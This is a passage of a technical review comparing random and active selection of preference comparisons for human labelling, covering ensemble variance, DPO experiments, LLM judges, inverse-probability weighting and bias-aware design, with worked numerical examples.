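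No published study appears to have run the whole loop on human preference data, from judge panel through fitted item model, ranking and human labels to re-estimation. Several have built parts of it. *DIAL* combines judges, corrected for position bias, with a small number of human comparisons, but leaves the cost-aware choice of those comparisons to future work. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) comes closest, using judges' discrepancies to guide which comparisons people label. Zouhar and colleagues used existing human scores and selected each subset all at once, so their experiments didn't test re-estimation. Boubdir and colleagues didn't use judges or fit an item model.

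Re-estimation could help a great deal, since early human labels might correct poor judge-based parameters before the developer has spent much. But it may not help, because the first batch contains only comparisons that the judges selected as informative and so reveals little about what they missed. To find out, a developer would have to run the loop on a real pool and pay people to label a second batch of equal cost, drawn at random from the same pool.

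## The case for choosing at random

A developer who draws 2,000 comparisons at random from a pool of 10,000 gets a sample that resembles the pool. If a fifth of the prompts ask for help with code, so will about a fifth of the sample, and the same holds for properties that nobody thought to record. The developer can therefore use the labels to estimate how often people would prefer one system's answers to another's across the whole pool, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Judge-selected comparisons don't provide this estimate on their own, which is why the selection rules of Zouhar and colleagues distorted the systems' absolute scores.

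Random selection also doesn't depend on any model's output. If a whole panel of judges is biased toward long answers or misses the same kind of mistake, that doesn't affect which comparisons people annotate. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance how the labels will be used. A random sample collected to train a reward model can later be used to check a judge or rank two systems, while comparisons chosen because one reward model's predictions were uncertain suit that model and perhaps no other.

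The obvious weakness of random selection is that it can miss rare material. If the pool holds ten prompts about drug doses, a random fifth of the pool will contain two of them on average, and about one such sample in ten will contain none. Many random labels also go to comparisons whose outcome the reward model could already predict. Despite these weaknesses, in many experiments, methods designed to find gaps in what the reward model has learned have not easily beaten random selection.

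### Asking where reward models disagree

The simplest such method, uncertainty sampling, picks the comparisons for which the reward model's predicted preference is closest to 50%. A prediction near 50% can mean that the model has had too little training data or that people disagree about the comparison, and more labels help only in the first case. To distinguish the two cases, researchers train several reward models on the same labels, with different random starting points or different subsamples. If three models give answer A probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.107, so at least two of the models are wrong and more labels could correct them. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero, and the comparison is probably a toss-up for people too.

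*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) names this ensemble variance as a popular rule for choosing comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) list it with several other rules, including expected information gain, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Unlike the judges on a panel, the members of an ensemble learn from the human labels collected so far. Their disagreement shrinks on questions those labels have settled, but the developer must buy some labels before making the first selection.

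In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used ensemble variance to choose the comparisons used to teach simulated robots to move and programs to play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. The system trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as people would see, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

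Christiano and colleagues also ran the system with randomly chosen pairs, using labels computed from each task's true score (700 per robot task and 5,500 per game). They called the variance rule a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving later counted an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks (*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, 2022). Christiano's team put more emphasis on when the labels were collected. When they collected all the labels at the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

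Gleave and Irving then tried the same idea on language, using real human labels for about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. They tested plain uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance, and Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and takes the comparison that member scores highest. None was significantly more accurate than random selection over five runs.

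Gleave and Irving offer an explanation for each failure. Labellers disagree much more about some summaries than others, so plain uncertainty sampling keeps choosing comparisons on which people are split. The ensemble should have avoided this, but its members all started from the same pretrained language model and remained too similar. When Gleave and Irving tested how well the ensemble's variance predicted its errors, the correlation was at most 0.36, even with 42 members. A panel of judges that share most of their errors, like Kohli's nine, has a similar weakness.

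There was also little room for improvement. A reward model of the same size trained on the full dataset agreed with the labellers only 61.8% of the time, so even a perfect selection rule could make a difference only within the 12 points between a coin flip and that figure. Gleave and Irving also note that they studied only summaries and could select only from existing pairs, when newly written ones might have been more informative.

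### A test on newer language models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the contest with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They used online DPO, in which the model writes the candidate answers, called on-policy answers, while it is being trained.

Their selection rule has two stages. The first keeps the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write. It samples M answers y to each prompt x and estimates the entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's possible answers are, as

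H ≈ −(1/M) Σ log π(y | x),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The second stage picks the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implicit reward, which in DPO is

r = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π₀ is the probability before preference training and β is a constant. If training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other, the gap is β log 4, or about 1.39β.

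The rule therefore selects prompts with many possible answers, then pairs in which the model rates one answer clearly higher. Neither stage measures how much is unknown about what people prefer. As written, the entropy formula also sums over every word of an answer, so prompts that draw long answers look more uncertain.

Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following), with 10,000 examples for each. Three reward models of different strength (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and OpenAI's GPT-5 family provided all the labels, in place of people. The team measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to those from before preference training, and how accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks. They ran each setting three times.

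Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. It led in all six combinations with GPT-5 judges, by 3 to 19 percentage points. In two of those six, the model trained on actively selected pairs won slightly less than half of its comparisons against the model before preference training.

There is some reason to doubt the win rates. In one run with the Beaver judge, Google's Gemma-2B model gradually stopped answering. By step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty, and Beaver still preferred them more than 70% of the time. Active selection looked most useful against this kind of collapse. On harmlessness with Beaver, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.55 points of benchmark accuracy under random selection and gained 0.06 under active selection. The standard deviation under random selection was 15.90, about what one collapsed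 run and two normal ones would produce.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection might reduce variance in fragile settings, but their results are mixed. On instruction following with the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.42 points under active selection and gained 1.11 under random selection. With Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both. Three runs are too few to tell whether a selection rule prevents a failure that happens in perhaps one run in three.

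Active selection also took 20 times as long per cycle of choosing, labelling and training, at 181 seconds rather than 9. This is a serious drawback when a model supplies the labels within seconds. It would matter much less with human annotators, because 64 labels would cost $47 at the memory project's 74 cents per label and take people far longer than three minutes.

The paper's explanation is that pretraining already gives modern language models most of the knowledge they need, so preference training mainly adjusts their style. Answers sampled from the model itself are then varied and relevant enough that almost any selection of them can produce this adjustment. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it, because they didn't vary the amount of pretraining while holding everything else fixed. They also covered only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters.

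### A pool built to defeat random selection

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that random selection can fail badly. The proof constructs a pool of N prompts, each with a better answer and a worse one. The reward model's only input is the difference between the two answers on two features. This difference is (1, 0) for all prompts but one, and (−½, √3/2) for the remaining one. The true weights on the features are α(½, √3/2), so the better answer's true reward is higher by α/2 on every prompt.

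If we draw T prompts at random, with T much smaller than N, the sample probably misses the odd prompt. If α is also large, the annotator probably picks the better answer every time. The reward model that best fits these labels has weights (α, 0), all on the first feature, so on the odd prompt it scores the better answer α/2 below the worse one. With α set to 2 log(N − 1), the probability of this error is at least 1 − 2T/N, which is 98% for 100 labels from a pool of 10,000 prompts.

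Das and colleagues' method, Active Preference Optimization, picks the comparison whose feature difference lies furthest from what the existing labels cover. In this pool, it would select the odd prompt within its first two labels. They prove an upper bound on the method's error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels (ignoring logarithmic factors), so four times as many labels roughly halve the bound.

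How much the proof should worry a developer depends on how they measure error. Das and colleagues score a method by its loss on its worst prompt. In the pool of 10,000 prompts, the reward model is wrong by about 9.2 units on one and right on the other 9,999, so its average loss per prompt is less than 0.001. That is negligible for a chatbot's everyday helpfulness, but the worst case may be the right measure if the prompt it gets wrong is about drug doses.

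The practical version of the algorithm ignores how likely people are to choose either answer and selects comparisons only for differences that earlier labels have not covered. The proof therefore supports coverage but not seeking out contested comparisons. Sorting the prompts by topic and sampling from each group would provide some of that coverage without a model of preferences.

The experiments favour active selection but are small. The first used GPT-2 on movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of annotators. A reward model trained on an actively selected 5% of 5,000 comparisons beat one trained on a random 40%. The second used Gemma-2B and a training set that Das and colleagues built from a public dialogue dataset. Of its 8,000 comparisons, 4,500 were near-ties, a setting in which they say random selection is more likely to do harm. Active selection won 60% to 40%, as judged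 by a reward model.

### Large savings, with models as annotators

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage on a more realistic scale. For each prompt, each of 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters writes an answer. An ensemble predicts a reward and a margin of uncertainty for each answer, and a selection rule picks two answers to label. The ensemble then learns from the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

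The paper introduces two rules for choosing pairs of answers with a wide gap in quality. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible reward for every answer and picks the answer with the highest, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer has the best chance of beating the other under the most favourable assumptions. The table shows the gain over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle column averages four benchmarks after DPO training, and the last gives the score of a separately trained reward model on RewardBench 2.

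| How the rule picks two answers | Model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A small and a large Qwen model, no labels (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

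Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the middle column and 0.02 in the last column as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair did worse than random selection for DPO and no better for reward models. The best-performing rules selected pairs in which one response was clearly better than the other.

The headline result, that 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules beat 60,000 random ones, is for DPO. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs, a third fewer, to match the full dataset without active selection. DeltaQwen, the best method for DPO, uses no labels. It assumes that an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters is better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. A wide gap in quality therefore seems to matter more for DPO than anyone's judgment of which answer is better. But the same data produced by far the worst reward model in the table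 and did poorly with two alternatives to DPO. Random selection did well for reward models and, given enough data, with both alternatives, which supports the claim that random data are easier to reuse.

A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, produced all the labels. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the answer with the higher average won. The ensemble was therefore learning to predict one judge with fixed preferences, a simpler target than many annotators who disagree with each other and with themselves. When Qwen scores two answers far apart, a person may also see little difference between them or prefer the other one. The team had computed Qwen's scores for every answer in advance, so the one-sixth figure describes labels that a developer could have skipped, and nobody has yet checked it against the cost of human annotation.

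The judges' shared preferences probably don't explain the whole gain. Much of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which is graded by a language model, but without that benchmark DRTS still gained 0.083 on average and random selection gained 0.036. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems with definite answers, DRTS gained 0.055 and random selection gained 0.024.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also found a large saving, using ensemble variance. For each prompt, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters wrote 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The rule was to pick the pair on which the predictions of an ensemble of 100 small networks varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it ranked the pair "positive" and "Neutral." above the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method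 matched conventional training on 200,000.

The annotator was again a model, but it was trained on real human feedback and programmed to choose with some randomness. The tenfold figure also combines the effects of two changes. The conventional baseline collected all its answers from the original model, while the new method kept updating the model and collecting labels on its latest answers. A third version also updated continuously but showed the annotator two of the 16 answers, chosen at random, and it still did much better than the conventional baseline. Only the remaining gap between this version and the full method is due to selecting which answers to compare, and Asghari and colleagues do not quantify it.

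### Why the experiments disagree

Oh and colleagues suggest that selection can add little when the starting model is already strong. If so, it should help most when training starts from scratch. Christiano and colleagues' results on robots fit this prediction, as does the failure of selection on Reddit summaries. But selection also helped Melikidze and colleagues, who started from an 8-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, and Asghari and colleagues, who started from one with 9 billion parameters. Both models are larger than any in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

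The pool of answers explains more. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and dreadful answers, so there are many wide gaps for a rule to select. Oh and colleagues also looked for wide gaps, but among answers from a single small model. The pool can't fully explain the difference, since Asghari and colleagues also used answers from one model. However, they measured uncertainty with an ensemble trained on the labels instead of the language model's own word probabilities.

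*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) shows that the benefit of active selection depends heavily on the source of the uncertainty estimates. Active selection clearly beat random selection when the estimates came from an ensemble of separately trained networks. It failed with dropout, which switches off parts of one network at random, and only tied with random selection under the paper's own method. None of these experiments used a judge panel to estimate uncertainty.

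The experiments also differ in who labelled the comparisons. Among the language experiments, only Gleave and Irving's used human labels from a pool that nobody had arranged to favour selection, and in it random selection did about as well as active selection. The large savings all come from experiments in which models were the annotators. Human labels are noisier, which hurts any rule that favours close comparisons, and people's preferences may not match the gaps that a model estimates. However, Gleave and Irving used small models and a weak ensemble, so a modern version of their experiment could well give a different result.

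Selection rules help less when the labeling budget is very small or very large. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), selection by ensemble disagreement beat random selection on a simulated running robot, and the advantage was largest after 50 initial labels. With 25, the ensemble was probably too poorly trained for its disagreements to be informative. With 100, the reward model was already good with random selection. Those numbers apply to one simple task, and a language model would need far more labels to reach either point. A developer who can afford to label most of the pool has little to gain from any rule, because every rule would choose nearly the same comparisons.

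## The case for combining judge ratings with human labels drawn at known odds

Suppose a developer can afford 2,000 labels for a pool of 10,000 comparisons. Random selection gives every comparison a 20% chance of reaching a person. Selecting the 2,000 that judges rank highest gives those a 100% chance and the rest none. A third option is to have judges rate every comparison and use the ratings to set its sampling probability, the known chance that it goes to a person. A hard comparison might get a 50% chance and an easy one 12.5%, but none gets zero. A random draw then decides whether each comparison goes to a person. Since the developer knows the odds, they can correct for them afterwards.

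*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) presents a design in which a judge rates everything and people rate a subsample drawn at known odds, so the judge supplements human ratings instead of replacing them. Developers often justify replacing human ratings by reporting how often a judge agrees with people, but they can't use that agreement rate to decide how many human ratings they still need. With this design, they can calculate that number in advance.

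### Weighting labels by their odds

Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer system A to system B across the pool. The judges rate 8,000 comparisons as easy and 2,000 as hard. People would prefer A in 70% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, so the true figure is 64%. At the odds above, about 1,000 comparisons of each kind go to people, who choose A in about 700 of the easy ones and 400 of the hard ones. The plain average of these labels is 55%, which is too low because hard comparisons make up half the sample but only a fifth of the pool.

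Inverse-probability weighting fixes this by dividing each label by the chance it had of being in the sample. An easy label then counts for 8 comparisons and a hard one for 2:

(8 × 700 + 2 × 400) / 10,000 = 0.64.

Dividing each human label by its sampling probability gives an unbiased estimate however badly the judges chose the odds, as long as every probability is above zero. Let Yᵢ be 1 if a person would prefer A on comparison i and 0 otherwise, let πᵢ be the probability that the comparison goes to a person, and let Sᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Since Sᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, the expected value of SᵢYᵢ/πᵢ is πᵢ × Yᵢ/πᵢ = Yᵢ. The average of SᵢYᵢ/πᵢ over the whole pool therefore equals, in expectation, the share of comparisons on which a person would prefer A.

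The recorded odds have to match the real ones. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which proposes a method for checking updated models, allows the odds to depend on anything known before labelling, including judge scores, but the decision to ask a person must come before the label. Even then, annotators sometimes give unusable labels, like those the memory project discarded. If they do so more often on hard comparisons, the real odds of getting a usable label for those comparisons are lower than the developer recorded.

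### Correcting the judge's average

The judges' ratings also contain information about the 8,000 comparisons that nobody labels, but simply averaging them gives the judge's preference rate instead of people's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between the two. If people prefer A at rate θ, and the judge agrees with them at rate q₁ when they prefer A and q₀ when they prefer B, the judge prefers A at rate

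p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the judge's ratings give a rate of 60% when the true rate is 50%, and 84% when it is 90%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even a judge with 90% agreement can be off by 10 points in either direction. Its raw averages therefore guarantee the order of two systems only if the systems are more than 20 points apart.

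One remedy is to solve the formula for θ, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50. People label a calibration sample to estimate q₀ and q₁. With these error rates and a judge average of 30%, about 200 labels give a confidence interval narrower than 0.1. Lee and colleagues narrow the interval further by starting with a small pilot of about ten cases of each kind, then putting more labels where the judge's errors add most to the uncertainty. But if q₀ and q₁ are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2 and any error in p grows fivefold. The error rates must also be the same in the calibration sample as in the pool, which is unlikely if people mostly label comparisons that are hard for the judge.

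The other remedy adds the average difference between people and the judge to the judge's average. With inverse-probability weights, and with fᵢ as the judge's probability that A is preferred, the estimate over N comparisons is

(1/N) Σ [ fᵢ + (Sᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − fᵢ) ].

Suppose the judge's probabilities average 0.75 on the easy comparisons and 0.50 on the hard ones, which gives an overall estimate of 70%. The probabilities add up to 750 on the 1,000 labelled easy comparisons, where humans cast 700 votes for A, and to 500 on the 1,000 labelled hard ones, where humans cast 400. The weighted correction is (8 × −50 + 2 × −100) / 10,000 = −0.06, which lowers the estimate to 64%. Without the weights, the correction would be −0.075 and the estimate 62.5%.

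When all the odds are equal, this method is prediction-powered inference, a widely used way to combine a few true labels with many predictions. The judge affects the precision of the result but can't bias it, because each rating is added once and, on average, subtracted once. If the ratings are close to the human labels, the differences between them are small, and so is the error from sampling those differences. If the ratings are poor, the developer can multiply them by a factor between 0 and 1 to reduce their influence without introducing bias.

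Correcting the average doesn't reveal which individual ratings are wrong. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the judge's score for each comparison as a multiple of the human score plus terms for features such as length or sentiment. They estimate these terms from a small set of human labels. After correction, the ratings of six judges matched human ratings more closely on two benchmarks. The model removes only the biases its features describe, but a developer can use the corrected ratings as fᵢ and let the weighted human labels correct the remaining bias.

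### Zero and near-zero odds

Weighting can't correct for comparisons that have no chance of being sent to people. If the developer never sends people the 1,000 comparisons on which the judge is most confident, it can't learn from the labels how people would have voted on them. Even if people labelled all the other 9,000, the true win rate could still lie anywhere in a 10-point range. The developer could use the judge's ratings for the missing 1,000, but the result would then depend on ratings that nobody has checked against human votes.

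A similar rule applies to different kinds of labels. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between exact human answers and cheaper human judgments about which of two machine-made answers is closer. Each item has a known chance of getting an exact answer, a cheaper judgment, or neither. If the share of exact answers is negligible, the estimate doesn't settle on the true value, however many cheaper judgments the developer buys.

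The exception is a comparison whose result is already certain. *Pay Only for Disagreement* estimates how much an update changes a model's performance, and it collects labels only where the old and new versions disagree. Where they agree, the difference is known to be zero without a label.

Tiny probabilities don't bias the estimate, but they make it erratic. For a fixed pool and independent draws, the variance is

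(1/N²) Σ ((1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − fᵢ)².

The factor (1 − π)/π is 1 when the probability of human labeling is 0.5, 99 when it is 0.01 and 999 when it is 0.001. If the 1,000 confident comparisons each get a probability of 0.001, there is a 37% chance that people label none of them. If a person labels one and picks B where the judge gave A a 95% chance, that single label lowers the estimated win rate by 9.5 points. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the study, but it can be far off in the one study a developer runs.

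*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) deals with this by estimating how well the uncertainty scores reflect the model's real errors, then choosing odds between the score-based ones and equal ones. Setting a floor on the odds also helps. With a floor of 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 confident comparisons go to people, and no label counts for more than 20 comparisons. According to *Pay Only for Disagreement*, a stale, biased or even adversarial judge can waste the budget when there is such a floor, but it can't invalidate the confidence interval. The floor also gives people some chance of finding mistakes that all the judges share.

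### Which odds are best

The variance formula also shows how to set the odds. Let rᵢ be the typical size of the difference between a human label and the judge's rating on comparison i. The developer wants to minimize Σ rᵢ²/πᵢ while keeping Σ πᵢ equal to the budget. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one comparison to another doesn't change the first sum, so rᵢ²/πᵢ² must be the same for every comparison, which makes πᵢ proportional to rᵢ. Nobody knows rᵢ in advance, so *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses the model's uncertainty instead.

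Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, derive the best odds for ranking several systems. Their policy is A-optimal, which means that it minimises the sum of the variances of the systems' scores. When a comparison has two possible outcomes, the chance of asking a person is

π = |J| √(μ(1 − μ)) / √(λc).

Here μ is the probability that people prefer the first answer, which a judge can supply. J is the effect of that probability on the scores, c is the cost of the label, and λ is a constant that keeps spending within the budget. The policy raises any result below a chosen minimum to that minimum and lowers any result above 1 to 1.

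If two comparisons have the same J and c, one that the judge puts at 50% is five times as likely to go to a person as one it puts at 99%. Quadrupling the cost of a label halves the chance. Apart from the cost, the formula has the same form as the square root of item response information, a²P(1 − P), with J in place of the discrimination a. Both rules favour contested comparisons, but the A-optimal policy still sends some of the others to people. If the judge gives 99% where people are evenly split, the comparison has a fifth of the chance it should have of going to a person, which makes the scores less precise but doesn't bias them.

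So far, the measured gain from the policy is small. Frauen and colleagues compared it with random selection on simulated data, with 1,500 prompts and a budget of 2,000 labels. Over 50 runs, the policy reduced the average squared error by 4% to 15%, depending on how they defined the scores, and the confidence intervals overlapped for every definition. Correcting for bias mattered much more. In another simulation, with 1,000 samples, 95% confidence intervals for average win rates contained the true values 17% of the time without the correction and 94% with it.

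*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that the performance of such methods depends on how large the cheap rater's errors are overall, how much the expensive rater's scores vary, and how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread. Unevenly spread errors are what make unequal odds worthwhile. Suppose a judge is perfectly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often people choose each answer, and the budget covers a small part of the pool. If the judge gives one answer a 50% chance on 2,000 comparisons and a 99% chance on the other 8,000, sampling at the best odds takes 44% fewer labels than sampling at equal odds for the same precision. If the judge gives 80% instead of 99% on those 8,000, the saving is about 1%.

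The second case may be closer to real preference data. A person who picks one answer with probability 0.8 each time repeats their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), the same rate as in the memory project. When people's choices are that noisy on most comparisons, even perfect selection odds can hardly improve on random selection.

### How many labels a judge can save

Besides setting the odds, a judge's ratings can reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues worked out the limit for labels drawn at equal odds. Let ρ be the correlation between the human and judge scores across the pool. With unlimited judge ratings, weighted optimally, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what human labels alone would give, so a judge can save at most a fraction ρ² of the labels. For yes-or-no scores, no other unbiased method that treats the ratings as a black box can do better.

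They then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. This limit often applies to new models, which may well be better at a task than any judge available to grade them. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades can at best cut the number of labels to a quarter.

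Two judges that agree with the truth equally often can save different numbers of human labels. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. One judge accepts 800 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. Another accepts 850 of the correct answers and 50 of the wrong ones. Both judges are right 900 times. The first underrates the model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but after correction it could save up to 44% of the labels. The second estimates the accuracy exactly but could save only 20%, because it is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

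For preference comparisons, the model's "score" is the share of comparisons it wins. Between two closely matched systems this is about 50%, so a judge that agrees with people 70% of the time exceeds it and the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply. The ρ² limit still does. If the systems win equally often and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

| Agreement with human labels | Correlation ρ | Largest share of labels saved |
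|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 16% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 36% |
| 85.4% | 0.71 | 50% |

The memory project's off-the-shelf judge, at about 60%, would save almost nothing.

Experiments by Dorner and colleagues gave similar results. With GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers on the MT-Bench benchmark, the best possible factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat.

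The proof doesn't cover unequal odds, which could in principle save more labels. Dorner and colleagues tried correcting the judge separately within groups of questions. For leading models, this rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half compared with ordinary sampling within the same groups.

### Estimating a number or training a model

These designs estimate a fixed quantity, such as a win rate. The estimate can be accurate even if nobody knows how people would vote on most of the individual comparisons. It also doesn't matter whether a 50% split comes from taste or carelessness, because the developer has to average it out either way. A reward model, however, has to predict individual comparisons, including unlabelled ones, so the value of a label depends on how much it helps predict the others.

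*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) presents a method designed to produce a reward model that identifies the preferred answer in every comparison in the pool. Suppose the current estimate of the reward difference is 3 ± 2 on one comparison and 0.1 ± 0.5 on another. The first estimate is less precise, but the better answer is already clear, so the method chooses the second comparison for labeling. A rule that targets the largest uncertainty would choose the first. Zhao and Jun assume that one true reward explains everyone's choices and that there are no exact ties. As the reward difference approaches zero, the number of labels needed to determine the better answer grows rapidly, while the harm from getting it wrong shrinks.

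Inverse-probability weights serve a different purpose in training. If the reward model has the right form, choosing comparisons by their prompts and answers doesn't bias it, so the weights only add noise. If its form is wrong, it will fit some comparisons at the expense of others, and the weights make it fit the pool as a whole rather than the selected comparisons.

### Choosing what a biased judge should label

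*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* presents a method for training a reward model. The method selects comparisons for a judge to label, while people label a separate sample that the method does not select. The final reward model learns from both sets of labels. The method protects against judge bias through a statistical model of that bias and through the human sample, not through known odds.

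The paper shows how selecting comparisons can make a judge's harmless bias harmful. Suppose people are evenly split on three types of comparison, but the judge prefers the first answer 60% of the time. The first answer exceeds the second by 3, 2 and −1 on some feature. If the types make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, the average difference is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0, and the bias doesn't change the feature's estimated value. If the developer selects equal numbers of each type, the average difference is 4/3, and the bias raises the reward model's estimate of how much people like the feature.

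The method therefore models people and the judge together:

- P(people prefer A) = σ(xᵀθ)
- P(judge prefers A) = σ(xᵀθ + wᵀa)

Here σ turns a difference in reward into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, x is again the difference between the answers' features, and θ contains the reward weights. The features w describe where the judge departs from people, and a says how strongly. A judge label carries some information about θ and some about a, and the two overlap when a preference for a feature could belong either to people or to the judge alone. If A is the apparent information about θ, D the information about a, and C the overlap, the usable information about people is

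A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

In a case with one number for each, A = 10, D = 10 and C = 8 leave 10 − 64/10 = 3.6. The design criterion, which the paper names nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), selects comparisons to minimise

½ tr( G (A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ)⁻¹ ),

where the matrix G gives more weight to reward errors that would change the behaviour of a model trained on the reward.

The closest alternative, Target-info, uses A alone and so counts the overlap as information about people. In a simulation with 960 human and 960 judge labels, it did worse than random selection, with a scaled loss of 1.16 compared with 0.52 for random selection and 0.44 for NAOD. In another simulation, leaving the judge's bias out of the final reward model raised the loss from 0.70 to 27.6. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that when the statistical model ignored the judge's bias, better selection raised the share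 of top-ranked items found from 0.50 to only 0.51.

The main test used an archive from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, with 49,635 usable comparisons and stored verdicts from 17 judges. The researchers combined five human budgets, from 32 to 512 labels, with three judge budgets of 256, 512 and 1,024, for a total of 15 settings. They repeated each setting on 15 random splits of the data. The loss below, in thousandths, measures how differently a model trained on the learned reward would behave from one trained on a reference reward, which the researchers fitted to separate human labels.

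| How the judge's comparisons were chosen | Loss | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No judge labels | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Target-info | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Most information about all reward weights (D-optimal) | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD reduced the loss by 29% compared with Target-info and by 59% compared with random selection. But its accuracy in predicting human choices was only 0.05 percentage points higher than with random selection (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17). Choosing the most uncertain comparisons was again worse than choosing at random.

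The stated budgets also leave out most of the human labels. The researchers learned the judges' biases from 8,575 comparisons that both people and judges had already labelled. At 74 cents each, the human labels would cost about $6,300, compared with $379 for the largest human budget in the test.

NAOD's advantage over Target-info shrank as the judge budget grew. The table gives the reduction in loss, again in thousandths:

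| Human labels | 256 judge labels | 512 judge labels | 1,024 judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.10 | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 1.73 | 1.12 | 0.47 |
| 128 | 1.17 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 256 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The advantage shrank partly because more labels reduce the loss under any rule, which leaves less to gain. But it also shrank in relative terms, from 50% to 37% to 15%, as both budgets doubled twice, from 32 human and 256 judge labels to 128 and 1,024. Over the same steps, the share of comparisons that both rules selected rose from 45% to 57%, so the choice of rule made less difference.

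The paper's theory suggests another reason, which the Arena test didn't isolate. Part of the loss comes from errors in learning the judge's biases, and more judge labels don't reduce that part. In a simulation with 960 current labels of each kind, NAOD did worse than Target-info when it had learned the biases from 240 earlier cases, about as well with 960, and better with 1,920.

The gain also depended on the judge. It was largest for the base version of Llama-3-8B and two Dolphin models, for which Target-info was worst at separating the judge's preferences from people's. There was no gain for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a stronger judge.

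## Can language models predict which exam questions people find hard?

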